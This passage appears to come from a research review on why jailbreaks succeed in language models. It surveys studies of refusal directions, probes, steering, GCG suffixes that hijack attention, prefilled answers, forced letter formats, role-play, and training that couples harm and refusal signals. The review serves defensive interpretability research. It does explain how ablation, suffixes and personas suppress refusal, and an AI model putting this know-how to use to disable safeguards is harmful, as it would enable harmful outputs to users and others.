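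The result also conflicts less than it seems to with Ball and colleagues' finding that one attack's vector can cancel another attack. Ball and colleagues computed their vectors by comparing attacked requests with plain ones, while Kirch and colleagues trained their probes to distinguish attacked prompts that worked from those that failed. Several attacks could push the activations in a common direction and still differ in what determines whether the push is large enough to succeed. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that there may be universal features their probes cannot detect.

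### Using the probes to change behavior

To check whether the model uses what the probes read, Kirch and colleagues also intervened with them. For the linear probe, they steered with its weight vector at every token in a middle layer. A non-linear probe has no single direction to add. Instead they nudged each activation, over several steps, in whichever direction most changed the probe's prediction:

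$$h' = h - \eta \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the probe's output is from a chosen target, such as a confident prediction of success. The researchers kept only settings that left MMLU scores almost unchanged, and tested these on 100 plain harmful requests from a separate source.

The small neural network had the largest effects. Pushing activations toward predicted jailbreak success nearly doubled the rate of harmful answers, and pushing them toward predicted failure reduced it at least as much as safety fine-tuning on the same data. Kirch and colleagues take the network's advantage over the linear probe as evidence that the features behind jailbreak success are non-linear. That advantage could also come from the method, since the non-linear intervention computes a separate push for each activation, while the linear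 one applies the same push to all of them.

The interventions show that the probes detect something that affects the outcome, but they are much weaker evidence about whether attacks differ. The probes seem to have learned from all the attack types together, and the interventions then worked on requests with no attack applied, which is also what would happen if the attacks shared one mechanism.

### Explaining one jailbreak at a time

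If success depends on the attack and perhaps also on the request, it makes sense to explain each jailbreak separately. Kumar and Ahuja (2026) do this in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*. They point out that a strategy may work on a request about violence but fail on one about a cyberattack, and that averaging over many requests would hide this difference.

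The LOCA method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks an activation down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. People can often label these features. LOCA starts with a successful jailbreak and the plain request that the model refused, and aligns the tokens of the two prompts. For each token and feature, it estimates how much closer the model's prediction of its first word would move to the original refusal if the feature's value in the jailbreak were replaced with its value in the plain request. It makes the single replacement with the largest estimated effect, recalculates the estimates, and repeats until the model refuses.

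On a Llama chat model, about six such changes were enough on average. Two earlier methods that Kumar and Ahuja adapted to the task generally failed even after 20 changes. So a successful jailbreak may depend on a few specific changes rather than on a broad shift in the activations.

But LOCA looks for the shortest repair for each prompt, so it would return different lists of features for different prompts even if every feature fed the same refusal signal. The locations of the repairs give some support to the idea of a shared signal. In earlier layers, the most effective changes were at the words of the user's request, while in later layers almost all were at punctuation and at the formatting tokens just before the answer. Attacks that start at different points could therefore still act through the same last few tokens.

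### More than one direction controls refusal

The single-direction account of refusal can also be challenged without looking at any particular attack. If refusal depends on several signals, an attacker has several possible targets. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) looked for such signals in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

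Arditi and colleagues had found their vector by taking a difference in means. Wollschläger and colleagues instead started from a random vector and adjusted it by gradient descent until it met three conditions: adding it made the model refuse harmless instructions, ablating it made the model answer harmful ones, and ablating it left the model's answers to harmless instructions unchanged.

They then searched for several vectors at once, $b_1, \dots, b_N$, all at right angles to each other, and required every mixture of them with non-negative weights to control refusal too. The set of these mixtures is a concept cone:

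$$\mathcal{R}_N = \left\{ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0 \right\} \setminus \{0\}$$

The weights can't be negative because subtracting one of the vectors would reduce refusal while adding the others increased it. To test a cone, the researchers sampled 256 directions from it and ablated each one. They found working cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, although more of the sampled directions failed as the number of dimensions grew. Larger Qwen models supported cones with more dimensions than smaller Qwen models did.

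All the directions in a cone could act on the same mechanism, so a cone doesn't show that refusal has several. Perpendicular directions don't show this either. If $r$ and $v$ are perpendicular, ablating $v$ leaves the value along $r$ unchanged in that layer, but later layers combine the two in non-linear ways. On 128 harmful instructions, ablating either the ordinary refusal direction or a perpendicular one weakened the other in the later layers.

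Wollschläger and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter test, representational independence. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ pass it if ablating either one leaves the other equally strong at every layer $l$:

$$\cos\!\big(x^{(l)}, \lambda\big) = \cos\!\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{abl}(\mu)}, \lambda\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\!\big(x^{(l)}, \mu\big) = \cos\!\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{abl}(\lambda)}, \mu\big)$$

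Here $x^{(l)}$ is the normal activation at layer $l$, and $x^{(l)}_{\text{abl}(\mu)}$ is the same activation after $\mu$ is ablated throughout the network. Because the test covers every layer, it detects the indirect effects that a simple check for right angles misses.

Penalizing violations during the search yielded several directions that come close to meeting this standard, both with the ordinary refusal direction and with each other. Ablating any one of them jailbroke the models clearly more often than ablating a random vector, though each new direction tended to be weaker than the last. On Gemma 2 2B, the success rate rose with each additional direction ablated, and with four or more it was higher than when ablating the ordinary refusal direction. Ablating several ordinary refusal directions from different layers brought no such gain.

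This is good evidence that refusal has more than one part. The parts seem to make separate contributions that must add up to trigger a refusal. If they were complete backups for one another, ablating one would change little, because the others would still trigger a refusal. If so, an attacker could succeed by lowering any one contribution far enough, and a defense that protected only one would leave the rest exposed.

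It is less clear whether real attacks use these independent directions. Wollschläger and colleagues showed that a prompt can suppress one of them by adding a term to GCG that rewarded doing so. The resulting suffixes jailbroke the model 36% of the time, about as often as ablating the direction itself. But they designed those suffixes to target that direction, so the experiment doesn't show that a persona or a translation would suppress it without being designed to. Yu and colleagues stopped all four text attacks they tested by restoring a single refusal direction, which suggests that those attacks mainly weakened the ordinary refusal signal. Wollschläger and colleagues also note that their search may have missed fully distinct mechanisms because they trained all their directions toward the same example responses, which they had produced with the ordinary refusal direction.

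### Different kinds of refusal

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) also reject the single-direction account, in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*. They compare 11 kinds of refusal, rather than kinds of attack, grouped by the type of prompt a model may decline. Some categories involve harm, such as hate speech and help with crimes. Others are unrelated to safety and cover requests that lack information, need an ability the model doesn't have, or treat the model as a person with a body. One category covers harmless requests that sound dangerous.

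A refusal direction was computed for each category from 32 prompts in that category and 32 harmless ones. On Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were close to perpendicular. The directions for the safety categories were more similar to each other than to the rest.

When the researchers steered with these directions, the differences almost disappeared. They used 200 prompts chosen so that each unmodified model refused exactly half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. On Gemma, adding any of the 11 directions raised both refusal rates to at least 92%. Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B-Chat behaved similarly, except that the direction for incomplete requests had only a moderate effect on Llama and almost none on Qwen. The style of the refusals still varied with the direction. One direction produced reminders that the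 model isn't human, another short statements of confusion, and others moral objections or legal disclaimers.

The ablation results were less uniform. On Gemma, ablating the direction for a single category turned at most 14% of refusals of harmful prompts into answers, and under 5% for most categories. Ablating a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories turned 81% into answers. On Llama, the figure was 70% for the mixed direction and 14% to 39% for the single-category ones. The results on Qwen were erratic, ranging from 1% to 74% for single-category directions, with 87% for the mixed one.

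Joad and colleagues explain this with sparse autoencoders. A few of the features that are more active when a model refuses are shared by all the categories, while many appear in only one or a few, such as a feature linked to legal disclaimers. Each category's direction would then be a different mix of largely the same features. Directions rebuilt from the refusal features alone had average cosine similarities of 0.85 to 0.97 with the originals, which supports this explanation.

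The ablation figures need some caution. Joad and colleagues also report that ablating the general safety direction made refusals in the safety categories collapse, while 30% to 50% of refusals in the other categories remained. That is hard to reconcile with their result on Gemma's common test set, where ablating the same direction reversed 2% of refusals. Directions based on 32 prompts may also be noisy, and adding a noisy direction can still push a model toward refusing even if ablating it doesn't completely remove the refusal signal.

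The study gives only limited support to the view that jailbreaks exploit many distinct weaknesses. Kumar and Ahuja suggest that an attack suppressing the features specific to one category might work on hate speech and fail on crime. But the categories also share a large core, so a single attack could weaken every kind of refusal at once.

### Suffixes that take over attention

Attacks whose mechanisms researchers have traced step by step provide a more direct argument for distinct weaknesses. Of these, GCG suffixes are the best understood. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, by Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, examined 1,200 GCG suffixes on Gemma 2 2B. Each suffix was optimized for one harmful instruction and then tested on 741 harmful instructions.

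The researchers took 1,000 successful suffix attacks and blocked attention from the suffix's tokens to one later part of the text at a time, to find out where the suffix acts. Nearly every attack failed when they blocked the path to the formatting tokens just before the answer, but blocking other paths only occasionally made an attack fail. They also copied the attention output at those formatting tokens from successful attacks into failed ones with the same instruction, and most of the failed attacks then succeeded.

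GCG suffixes contributed over 1.5 times as much as other suffixes to attention's output at the last formatting token before the model's answer. The other suffixes included a handwritten jailbreak that pressures the model to cooperate. In some layers the GCG suffix accounted for nearly all of the output, and the harmful instruction's share almost vanished from early layers on, so the request had hardly any influence on how the model began its answer. Across 350 suffixes, those that contributed more at one layer in the later middle of the network also tended to work on more instructions, with a rank correlation of 0.55.

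The handwritten jailbreak works without this extreme level of control over attention, so GCG seems to exploit a weakness of its own. The researchers also weakened the strongest 1% of attention links from the user's message to the formatting tokens by 90%. On a set of GCG prompts that had worked 60% of the time, success fell to 9% on Gemma 2, 16% on Qwen2.5 and 24% on Llama 3.1, while scores on general benchmarks dropped by at most about two percentage points.

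*Attention Slipping* (2025) disputes that this is special to suffixes. It reports a similar shift of attention away from the harmful request under AutoDAN and under many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of a compliant assistant. The researchers masked random parts of each jailbreak and measured attention and success on four models as they reduced the masking from all of the jailbreak to none. Success rose steadily. Both papers could be right if many attacks draw attention away from the request and GCG does so to an unusual degree. AutoDAN and many-shot prompts are also long, and almost any added text will take up some of the model's attention.

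Even if GCG prompts work by taking over the model's attention, they may still share an internal step with other jailbreaks. Arditi and colleagues saw the refusal signal fall when a suffix drew attention away from the request, so taking over attention may be how GCG lowers that signal.

### Prefilled answers

Weakening the links between the user's message and the formatting tokens stops most GCG attacks, but it would not address the effect of a prefilled answer. A language model processes text in order, so words placed at the start of its answer can affect only later activations, not those the prompt has already produced.

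In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) studied jailbreaks in four small models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a short willing opening cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. When Kwon blocked the early part of the answer from attending to that opening, refusals rose to 24%. Refusals were at 1% when the same amount of attention to other parts of the prompt was blocked instead.

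Kwon then repeated the test on the base version of the model, which has had no safety training. The opening had the same influence there. Blocking attention to it cut the share of harmful continuations from 64% to 25%, while the control left it at 64%. A version with seven billion parameters behaved similarly. Most of the attack's effect therefore comes from language models' ordinary tendency to continue a text consistently, as Wei and colleagues had proposed for prefix injection. If so, this attack exploits something more general than a flaw in how the model recognizes or refuses harm.

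GCG suffixes do more than make the model start its answer willingly. In the tests on Gemma 2 2B, attacks that prefilled a willing opening were more successful with a GCG suffix than with a neutral one. Blocking the suffix's path to the formatting tokens stopped most of these combined attacks, even though the opening was already in place. The two techniques seem to contribute separately.

Kwon also looked for a single direction behind the decision to refuse. With a weaker opening, the model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered 29, so the two groups differed in the outcome but not in the attack. Kwon used AUC to measure how well the two groups could be separated. AUC is the probability that a random refused request scores higher than a random answered one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best single direction, across all layers and the first four positions of the answer,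 reached 0.727, while a linear probe that could combine all the dimensions reached about 0.85. Steering along the average difference between the two groups restored no refusals at any strength. Removing each of the 336 attention heads in turn didn't stop the model from refusing plain harmful requests.

Kwon concludes that the decision is spread over many dimensions and that no single direction captures it well enough to be useful. Both AUC figures are rough because they come from 70 requests, and 0.727 is optimistic because it is the highest of many attempts. On SmolLM2, another of the four models, one direction did as well as the full probe. SmolLM2 also refused the least, declining only 63% of plain harmful requests, and Kwon suggests that a weak refusal mechanism may need fewer dimensions.

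Other results in the same study also count against the conclusion. Adding a harmfulness direction at the answer's tokens restored 48% of refusals, compared with 14% for random directions of the same length. Kwon restored more by taking the model's average activation early in a normal refusal, subtracting its average activation in the same part of an attacked answer, and adding the difference during new attacks. This restored 74% of refusals on requests not used to compute the difference, while a random vector restored none. Adding the difference only in the first half of the answer worked about as well as adding it throughout.

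As the method is written up, the difference Kwon adds is between two averages, so it is a single vector of the same kind that Arditi and colleagues used, although Kwon describes it as the model's full refusal state rather than a single direction. The method's success suggests that one direction can restore refusal under this attack if researchers compute it from the answer rather than the prompt. The weakness would still differ from GCG's in where and when it arises, but perhaps less in what has to be restored.

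### Forced answer formats

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* studies prompts that demand a single-letter answer, without disguising the question or arguing that the model should answer it. The researchers compared 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous topics in biology, chemistry and computer security with open-ended versions of the same questions on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. The models almost never refused the multiple-choice version, even for questions they refused most of the time in open-ended form. The models answered those questions correctly about as often as the other multiple-choice questions.

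The trigger was the instruction to reply with only a letter, rather than the list of options. On questions that Llama usually refused, the probability that its first word was typical of a refusal was about 50% when the prompt contained only the question and options. Adding the instruction to either the system prompt or the user's message lowered this to about 5%. Telling the model only that the question was multiple-choice had much less effect.

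To see how multiple-choice questions avoid refusal, researchers trained a tool that estimates at each layer which token the model would produce if it stopped there. For open-ended questions, the refusal word became gradually more likely from about layer 11 of Llama's 32 layers. For multiple-choice questions it never did, and the probability of the correct letter jumped between layers 15 and 18. The researchers conclude that settling quickly on a letter displaces the slower process that leads to refusal.

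In a causal test on Llama, disabling the ten attention heads that contribute most to the answer letters lowered the probability of the correct letter from about 77% to 65% and raised that of the refusal word from under 1% to about 5%. Disabling random heads in the same layers changed little. On Qwen3-8B, disabling the top ten heads did not bring back the refusal word.

This is weak support for the explanation. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, so making the letters less likely leaves more probability for the other tokens, including the refusal word. The disabled heads are also in layers 24 to 31, well after the letter has become likely. Llama's activations already differ between the two question formats at layer 11, before the letter's probability starts to rise, so settling on a letter at layer 15 cannot have caused that difference. At layer 11, open-ended questions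 that the model usually refuses have a cosine similarity of about 0.11 with the refusal direction. The same questions in multiple-choice form have a similarity of about 0.035, close to the 0.03 of harmless text. The format instruction may instead keep the refusal signal from forming, which would make this attack another way of lowering the signal that Arditi and colleagues found.

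## The case for two separable failures: missing the harm and failing to refuse

A refusal signal can be too weak because the model never represented the request as harmful, or because it represented the harm but didn't turn it into a refusal. On the two-step account, these are separate failures, and a jailbreak needs only one of them. A disguised request could keep the model from representing the harm, while a persona could leave that representation intact and block the refusal.

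*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of encoded prompts, points out that the two failures need different remedies. If the model no longer represents the harm, it needs more or better safety data. If it still represents the harm, the fix has to target how the model uses that information. Refusal rates look the same in both cases, so researchers have to measure both harm recognition and refusal inside the model.

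### Harm and refusal at different tokens

The main evidence that recognizing harm and refusing are separate steps comes from Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They noticed that chat models refuse far fewer harmful instructions when the formatting tokens after the instruction are missing, which suggested that refusal forms at those tokens, after the model has processed the whole request. They therefore compared activations at the last token of the instruction with those at the last token of the full prompt.

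To separate harm from refusal, the researchers looked at exceptions to the models' usual behavior: plain harmful instructions that a model answered, and harmless ones that it refused. For each exception $x$, they checked which of the two normal groups its activation resembled more:

$$s(x) = \cos\big(h(x), \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}\big) - \cos\big(h(x), \mu_{\text{answered harmless}}\big)$$

Each $\mu$ is the center of a group. The exceptions grouped by harm at the end of the instruction, so a harmful instruction that the model answered still resembled the other harmful ones. They grouped by behavior at the end of the prompt, where the same instruction resembled the harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues also checked the tokens between these two positions and just before the first. The last token of the instruction was the only one where both kinds of exception grouped by harm in every model.

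This result could also mean that the model changes its judgment of the harm between the two tokens, in which case both positions would encode harm. To rule this out, the researchers extracted a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second, then tested the effect of each. Adding either direction made Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 refuse harmless instructions, so refusal alone could not distinguish the two.

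Their solution was a reply-inversion test. After each instruction, they asked whether the prompt could cause harm and told the model to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A model that recognizes harm therefore has to say so with an agreeable word. The model normally replied "No" for harmless instructions. Adding the harmfulness direction changed this reply to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally did not. For harmful instructions, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the reply from "Certainly" to "No".

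This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgment of harm. The evidence that the refusal direction doesn't affect that judgment is weaker, because "No" is both the correct reply for a harmless instruction and a word that can start a refusal. According to the slides by Zhao and colleagues, adding the refusal direction also changed the reply for harmful instructions to "No", which taken literally means that the instructions are harmless. The direction more likely pushes the model toward negative words whatever the question, which is close to the researchers' interpretation. Still, the two directions had opposite effects on the reply to the same question, so they can't be the same signal.

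### Jailbreaks that leave the harm signal in place

Zhao and colleagues then measured both signals under three kinds of jailbreak: optimized suffixes, persuasion and prompt templates. The refusal signal fell overall, but the harm signal stayed high for some jailbreak prompts. Ball and colleagues had found a weaker harm signal under most effective jailbreaks, so it seems that some jailbreaks weaken the harm signal and others leave it high.

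Latent Guard, a detector built on the harm signal, gives a better idea of how often that signal survives a jailbreak. It classifies a request by whether its activation at the end of the instruction is closer to the harmful or the harmless group. On persuasion prompts that had jailbroken Qwen2, Zhao and colleagues report 75% accuracy, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. So Qwen2 had represented the harm in most of these prompts but failed to refuse. It may not have represented the harm in the quarter that Latent Guard missed, which would mean that a single attack family can cause both failures.

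The harm signal also survived an attack on the weights. After fine-tuning that taught the models to accept harmful instructions, it was largely unchanged.

### Three attacks on two axes

*HARC* extends this comparison to the start of the answer. It computes one pair of harmfulness and refusal directions from the same two positions in the prompt, and a second pair from the first 32 tokens of the answer. In the second pair, the harmfulness direction comes from comparing harmful answers with harmless ones, and the refusal direction comes from comparing refusals with harmful answers. The researchers obtained the harmful answers by ablating the refusal direction from the prompt.

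The table shows each attack's pattern in the prompt and the signals during the answer. It covers successful attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, measured at a late layer where harm and refusal are clearly separate.

| Prompt | Harm signal before the answer | Refusal signal before the answer | Both signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | High | High | High |
| DAN (persona) | High | Suppressed | High |
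| PAIR (rewritten request) | Negative | High | High |
| CodeAttack (programming task) | Near zero | Near zero | Weaker |

DAN is a clear case of failing to refuse rather than missing the harm. CodeAttack looks like a case of missing the harm, since the prompt resembles a harmless one on both axes. But even with CodeAttack, some of the harm signal appears once the model is writing the harmful answer.

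PAIR doesn't fit the idea that a model has to represent harm before it can refuse, because its prompts activate the refusal direction despite a negative harm signal. The model also complies even though that direction is active. *HARC* argues that the signals during the answer come too late, because the model has already committed to complying. That could explain DAN, but under PAIR the refusal signal is high before the answer starts. Either this direction doesn't determine whether the model refuses, or something else outweighs it.

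The attack measurements cover only one other model, Qwen-2.5-7B. On Qwen, CodeAttack again overlaps with harmless prompts, but the results for PAIR are described inconsistently. In one passage PAIR has moderate to high values on both axes, while in another it makes the harm signal negative on both models. The three regions are therefore well documented only on Llama.

### Refusal that is present but outweighed

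An earlier study, *JailbreakLens* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024), suggests what might outweigh the refusal signal. It compared seven attacks on five Llama and Vicuna models and traced the contributions of individual attention heads. On Llama-2-7B, one head contributed most to words of refusal, such as "Sorry", and another to words of agreement, such as "Sure". The table scales each head's normal level to 1, using plain harmful prompts as the baseline for the refusal head and harmless prompts for the agreement head.

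| Prompt | Refusal head | Agreement head |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| GCG | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| PAIR | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| ReNeLLM (request inside a writing or table task) | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| CodeChameleon (code completion) | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| GPTFuzz (mutated handwritten templates) | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| AutoDAN | 0.76 | 0.02 |

GCG and PAIR leave the refusal head at full strength and raise the agreement head to nearly its level for harmless prompts. GPTFuzz and AutoDAN lower the refusal head and barely affect the agreement head. These results don't support He et al.'s conclusion that every attack both suppresses refusal and strengthens agreement. The PAIR result matches *HARC*, where the refusal signal was also high, and suggests that the second step, refusing, can fail when agreement competes with the refusal signal as well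 as when an attack suppresses that signal.

These are the direct contributions of two heads, so other parts of the model may behave differently. The pattern also changes between models. GPTFuzz lowered the refusal head's contribution to 0.28 on Llama-2-7B but only to 0.87 on Llama-3-8B.

*JailbreakLens* also used probes to check whether attacked prompts look harmful at each layer. On Llama-2-7B, prompts from DeepInception, ReNeLLM and CodeChameleon looked safe at every layer, while those from AutoDAN and PAIR looked harmful in the final layers. But the probes may have been detecting a coming refusal, so these results may not show which attacks hide the harm. The probes read the last token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found signals of refusal rather than harm, and two of the three kinds of probe had directions that translated into words like "Sure" and "cannot".

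The same problem affects the study's main quantitative result, a correlation of 0.64 to 0.79 between a prompt's safety score on the probe and how far the prompt shifted the two heads. The researchers scored the heads using words they had chosen with the probe's direction, so some correlation was likely from the start.

In some successful attacks, the model first refused with an apology, then gave the harmful answer anyway. For one AutoDAN prompt on Llama-2-7B, the refusal signal was strong for the first few words and then faded. The model had recognized the harm and started to refuse, so a full account needs to explain how a model keeps refusing as well as how it starts.

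### Role-play and prefilled answers

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) ran the most careful test of the account on a single attack family in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*. For each harmful request, they wrote a harmless one with the same topic and form, and placed both inside four role-play prompts. Across four models, average refusal rates on the harmful requests fell from 41–99% to about 10% or less.

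They then measured how much of the normal difference between harmful and harmless requests was left under role-play. If $r$ is the average difference in activations without role-play and $\delta$ is the difference with it, the share that remains is

$$\rho = \frac{\delta \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

On three of the models, when role-play removed a refusal, about 0.75 to 0.80 of the difference remained at the tokens of the request, but only 0.09 to 0.14 remained at the tokens that introduce the answer. This pattern would be expected if the models detected the harm but failed to refuse.

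Part of the contrast is unavoidable, because role-play instructions that come after the request can't change the activations at the request. The size of the drop also explains less than it seems to, because the model can still refuse after losing most of this signal. When it refused under role-play, only 0.26 to 0.30 of the difference remained at the start of the answer.

Restoring the missing difference raised refusals up to 100% at the best settings, although Chowdhury and colleagues computed and tested this correction on the same requests. In a separate test on new requests, they shifted activations to undo the average effect of adding a fictional scenario. This also raised refusals of the harmless counterparts, by 33.5 percentage points on Llama and 87.4 on Gemma. The shift seems to have made the models refuse more without restoring their ability to tell harmful requests from harmless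 ones.

Role-play may also break the second step in more than one place, since two parts of the same jailbreak can depend on different components of the model. On Llama-3.1-8B, the scenario acted largely through three attention heads in layer 15. Resetting their outputs to what they were without the scenario cut harmful answers by 56 points. For the closing instructions about how to answer, the same procedure worked best on a different component, in layer 10, where it cut harmful answers by 33 points.

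Prefilled answers are the simplest case because they leave the activations at the prompt unchanged. Kwon found that when four small models answered harmful prompts under this attack, a harm probe at the prompt still gave high readings, averaging 0.91 to 0.98, so the models had represented the harm and answered anyway. When a weaker prefill let some refusals through, refusal was somewhat more likely for prompts with higher harm readings (AUC 0.63 to 0.72). Refusal therefore still depends on recognizing the harm, even when an attack overrides the refusal.

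Multi-turn attacks may follow the same pattern. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) finds that directions for harmfulness remain more consistent under these attacks than directions separating successful attacks from failed ones. This support is indirect, because the success-failure directions only partly reflect refusal.

### Training the two signals together

If jailbreaks exploit a gap between recognizing harm and refusing, closing the gap should stop attacks on either side of it. The training method in *HARC* tries to do this. For a harmful prompt, let $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ be the cosine similarities between the model's activations and the two directions, each at its own token. Training then reduces

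$$L = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

with $m = 0.5$, so the penalty disappears once both signals are strong enough. For harmless prompts, a similar penalty discourages positive values of either signal. The method applies the same penalties during the answer, and adds terms that teach the model to write refusals and keep its other behavior stable.

In the table of results below, the attack scores are a judge's average harmfulness rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, not the share of attacks that succeeded. The last row gives the refusal rate on harmless requests from XSTest, many of which sound dangerous.

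| Test | Llama-3.1-8B before | After | Qwen-2.5-7B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| PAP (persuasion) | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.04 |
| DeepInception | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| CodeAttack | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 11% | 4% | 9% | 3% |

The results broadly fit this account. DAN and PAIR prompts started in different regions, but after training both moved to the same region as plain harmful requests. CodeAttack prompts stayed with the harmless ones, and the defense against CodeAttack improved least. Training can strengthen a signal of harm that is already present, but CodeAttack leaves almost none in the prompt. So the same defense can work against two attacks that break different steps, as long as each leaves some of that signal.

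Training on only the prompt or only the answer gives a sharper test. CodeAttack's harm signal appears mainly during the answer, so training on the answer should help most against it. It did on Llama, where the CodeAttack score (lower is better) was 0.22 with answer-only training and 0.27 with prompt-only training. On Qwen, answer-only training did worse, at 0.33 compared with 0.27. On each model, training on the prompt and answer together gave a worse score than training on either alone.

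Much of the improvement on the other attacks doesn't require the two directions. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data lowered Llama's scores for PAIR and PAP to 0.05 and 0.04. But it also raised the CodeAttack score to 0.46 and made the model refuse 24% of the harmless XSTest requests. So the clearest benefit of using the directions is that the model learns to refuse harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones.

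On the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the method cut CodeAttack from 0.69 to 0.24 and the other attacks to below 0.01. The researchers didn't test the method against attacks designed to get around it. They found that someone with access to the weights could undo it with about 160 harmful training examples.

### Do the two directions stay separate?

How far the harmfulness and refusal directions separate depends on the layer and the model. On Llama-3.1-8B, the directions from the prompt are most alike around layer 12 of 32 and nearly perpendicular in the late layers. On Qwen-2.5-7B, their cosine similarity stays between 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the network. *HARC* also compared the directions on Mistral, Phi-3 and Gemma 2. The separation before the answer was clearest on Llama and Gemma and weakest on Mistral and Qwen. This comparison used one layer per model, chosen by a score that rewards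 separation, so it probably overstates how distinct the directions usually are.

Low similarity between the two directions is also weaker evidence than it looks. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that activations effectively use about 8 to 15 dimensions at the formatting token just before the answer, on four models, and more than 33 at the tokens of the request, on the three models with a reported figure. The content of a request and the decision to refuse it appear at different kinds of token, so directions for the two would tend to look unrelated anyway.

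Intervention experiments are more convincing. On OLMo-3-7B, an open model, ablating the refusal direction cut refusals from 25% to zero and left the model's moral judgments almost unchanged. Reblitz-Richardson also followed this model through training. Its representation of moral content formed during pretraining and survived later stages with one adjustment. The refusal direction mostly formed after pretraining, with a cosine similarity of only 0.155 to its closest precursor. If developers add refusal to a model that already represents harm, it makes sense that one can fail while the other still works.

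Refusal seems to depend on different things in different model families. It responded mainly to harm in OLMo but to moral content more broadly in Llama, and the result for Qwen was unclear. The OLMo result rests on 42 pairs of requests, and the evidence for the other models is thinner. Still, an attack that gets past one model by hiding the harm might leave enough other moral content to trigger a refusal in another.

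The harm signal also does not always control refusal. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) studied a multilingual model that detects harm in much the same way in English and several Indian languages. Adding the harmfulness direction at layer 10 made a refusal word more likely, but the effect faded within about two layers and never reached the output. By contrast, adding a harmfulness direction was enough to cause refusals in the three models that Zhao and colleagues steered.

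## What steering and probing experiments can and cannot show

Ball and colleagues found that a steering vector derived from one jailbreak can stop most other jailbreaks, while Kirch and colleagues found that probes trained on some attacks often fail on the rest. Both groups took many of their jailbreaks from *Jailbroken* and ran them on open chat models of similar size, yet Ball's group infers a common mechanism and Kirch's group infers distinct ones. Much of the conflict comes from treating steering and probing results as answers to the same question, though they measure different things.

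### Two attacks with a shared part and a private part

A small example shows how both results could come from the same model. Suppose that two attacks shift the activations by

$$v_1 = s + p_1 \qquad\qquad v_2 = s + p_2$$

where $s$ is common to both attacks and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are private to one attack each. Let all three parts have length 1 and be at right angles to one another. Then $v_1 \cdot v_2 = s \cdot s = 1$, and each vector has length $\sqrt{2}$, so

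$$\cos(v_1, v_2) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{2}} = 0.5$$

This is close to the lowest average similarity that Ball and colleagues found on any of their four easier models (0.49). Subtracting $v_2$ while the model processes the first attack removes the shared part $s$ and leaves a shift of $v_1 - v_2 = p_1 - p_2$. If the first attack needs $s$ to succeed, it now fails, even though half of the squared length of $v_1$ came from its private part $p_1$.

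A probe could still fail to transfer from one attack to the other. This would happen if every attacked prompt received about the same amount of $s$, while the part private to each attack varied from request to request and determined whether the attack succeeded. A probe trained on the first attack would then learn to detect $p_1$, which carries no information about the second attack.

Attack vectors can all be similar to one another without sharing a common part. Three attacks could have the vectors $v_1 = a + b$, $v_2 = b + c$ and $v_3 = c + a$, where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are perpendicular, equal-length parts. Every pair again has a cosine of 0.5, but no part is common to all three. If each attack needs both of its parts, subtracting any one vector still stops the other two attacks. High similarity and successful cancellation are therefore as consistent with a few overlapping weaknesses as with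 a single one.

Wollschläger and colleagues showed that later layers mix directions that start out perpendicular, so the arithmetic holds only at the layer where the researchers subtract the vector. The length of a part also doesn't measure its effect. Most of the shared part could simply reflect a long, demanding prompt, with only a small fraction causing the jailbreak.

Experiments that go beyond cosines ask one of three questions, and each needs its own controls.

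| Test | What a positive result shows | Controls it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Push the model toward refusal during an attack | The attack has not disabled refusal beyond recovery | An unrelated direction that causes refusals equally well; harmless requests under the same push |
| Restore one signal to its value before the attack | The attack works at least partly by changing that signal | Each prompt's own earlier value; restoring other signals; harmless requests |
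| Predict success on a held-out attack | Some readable sign of success is common to several attacks | Equal numbers of successes and failures within each attack; a baseline that sees only the wording |

### Pushing toward refusal

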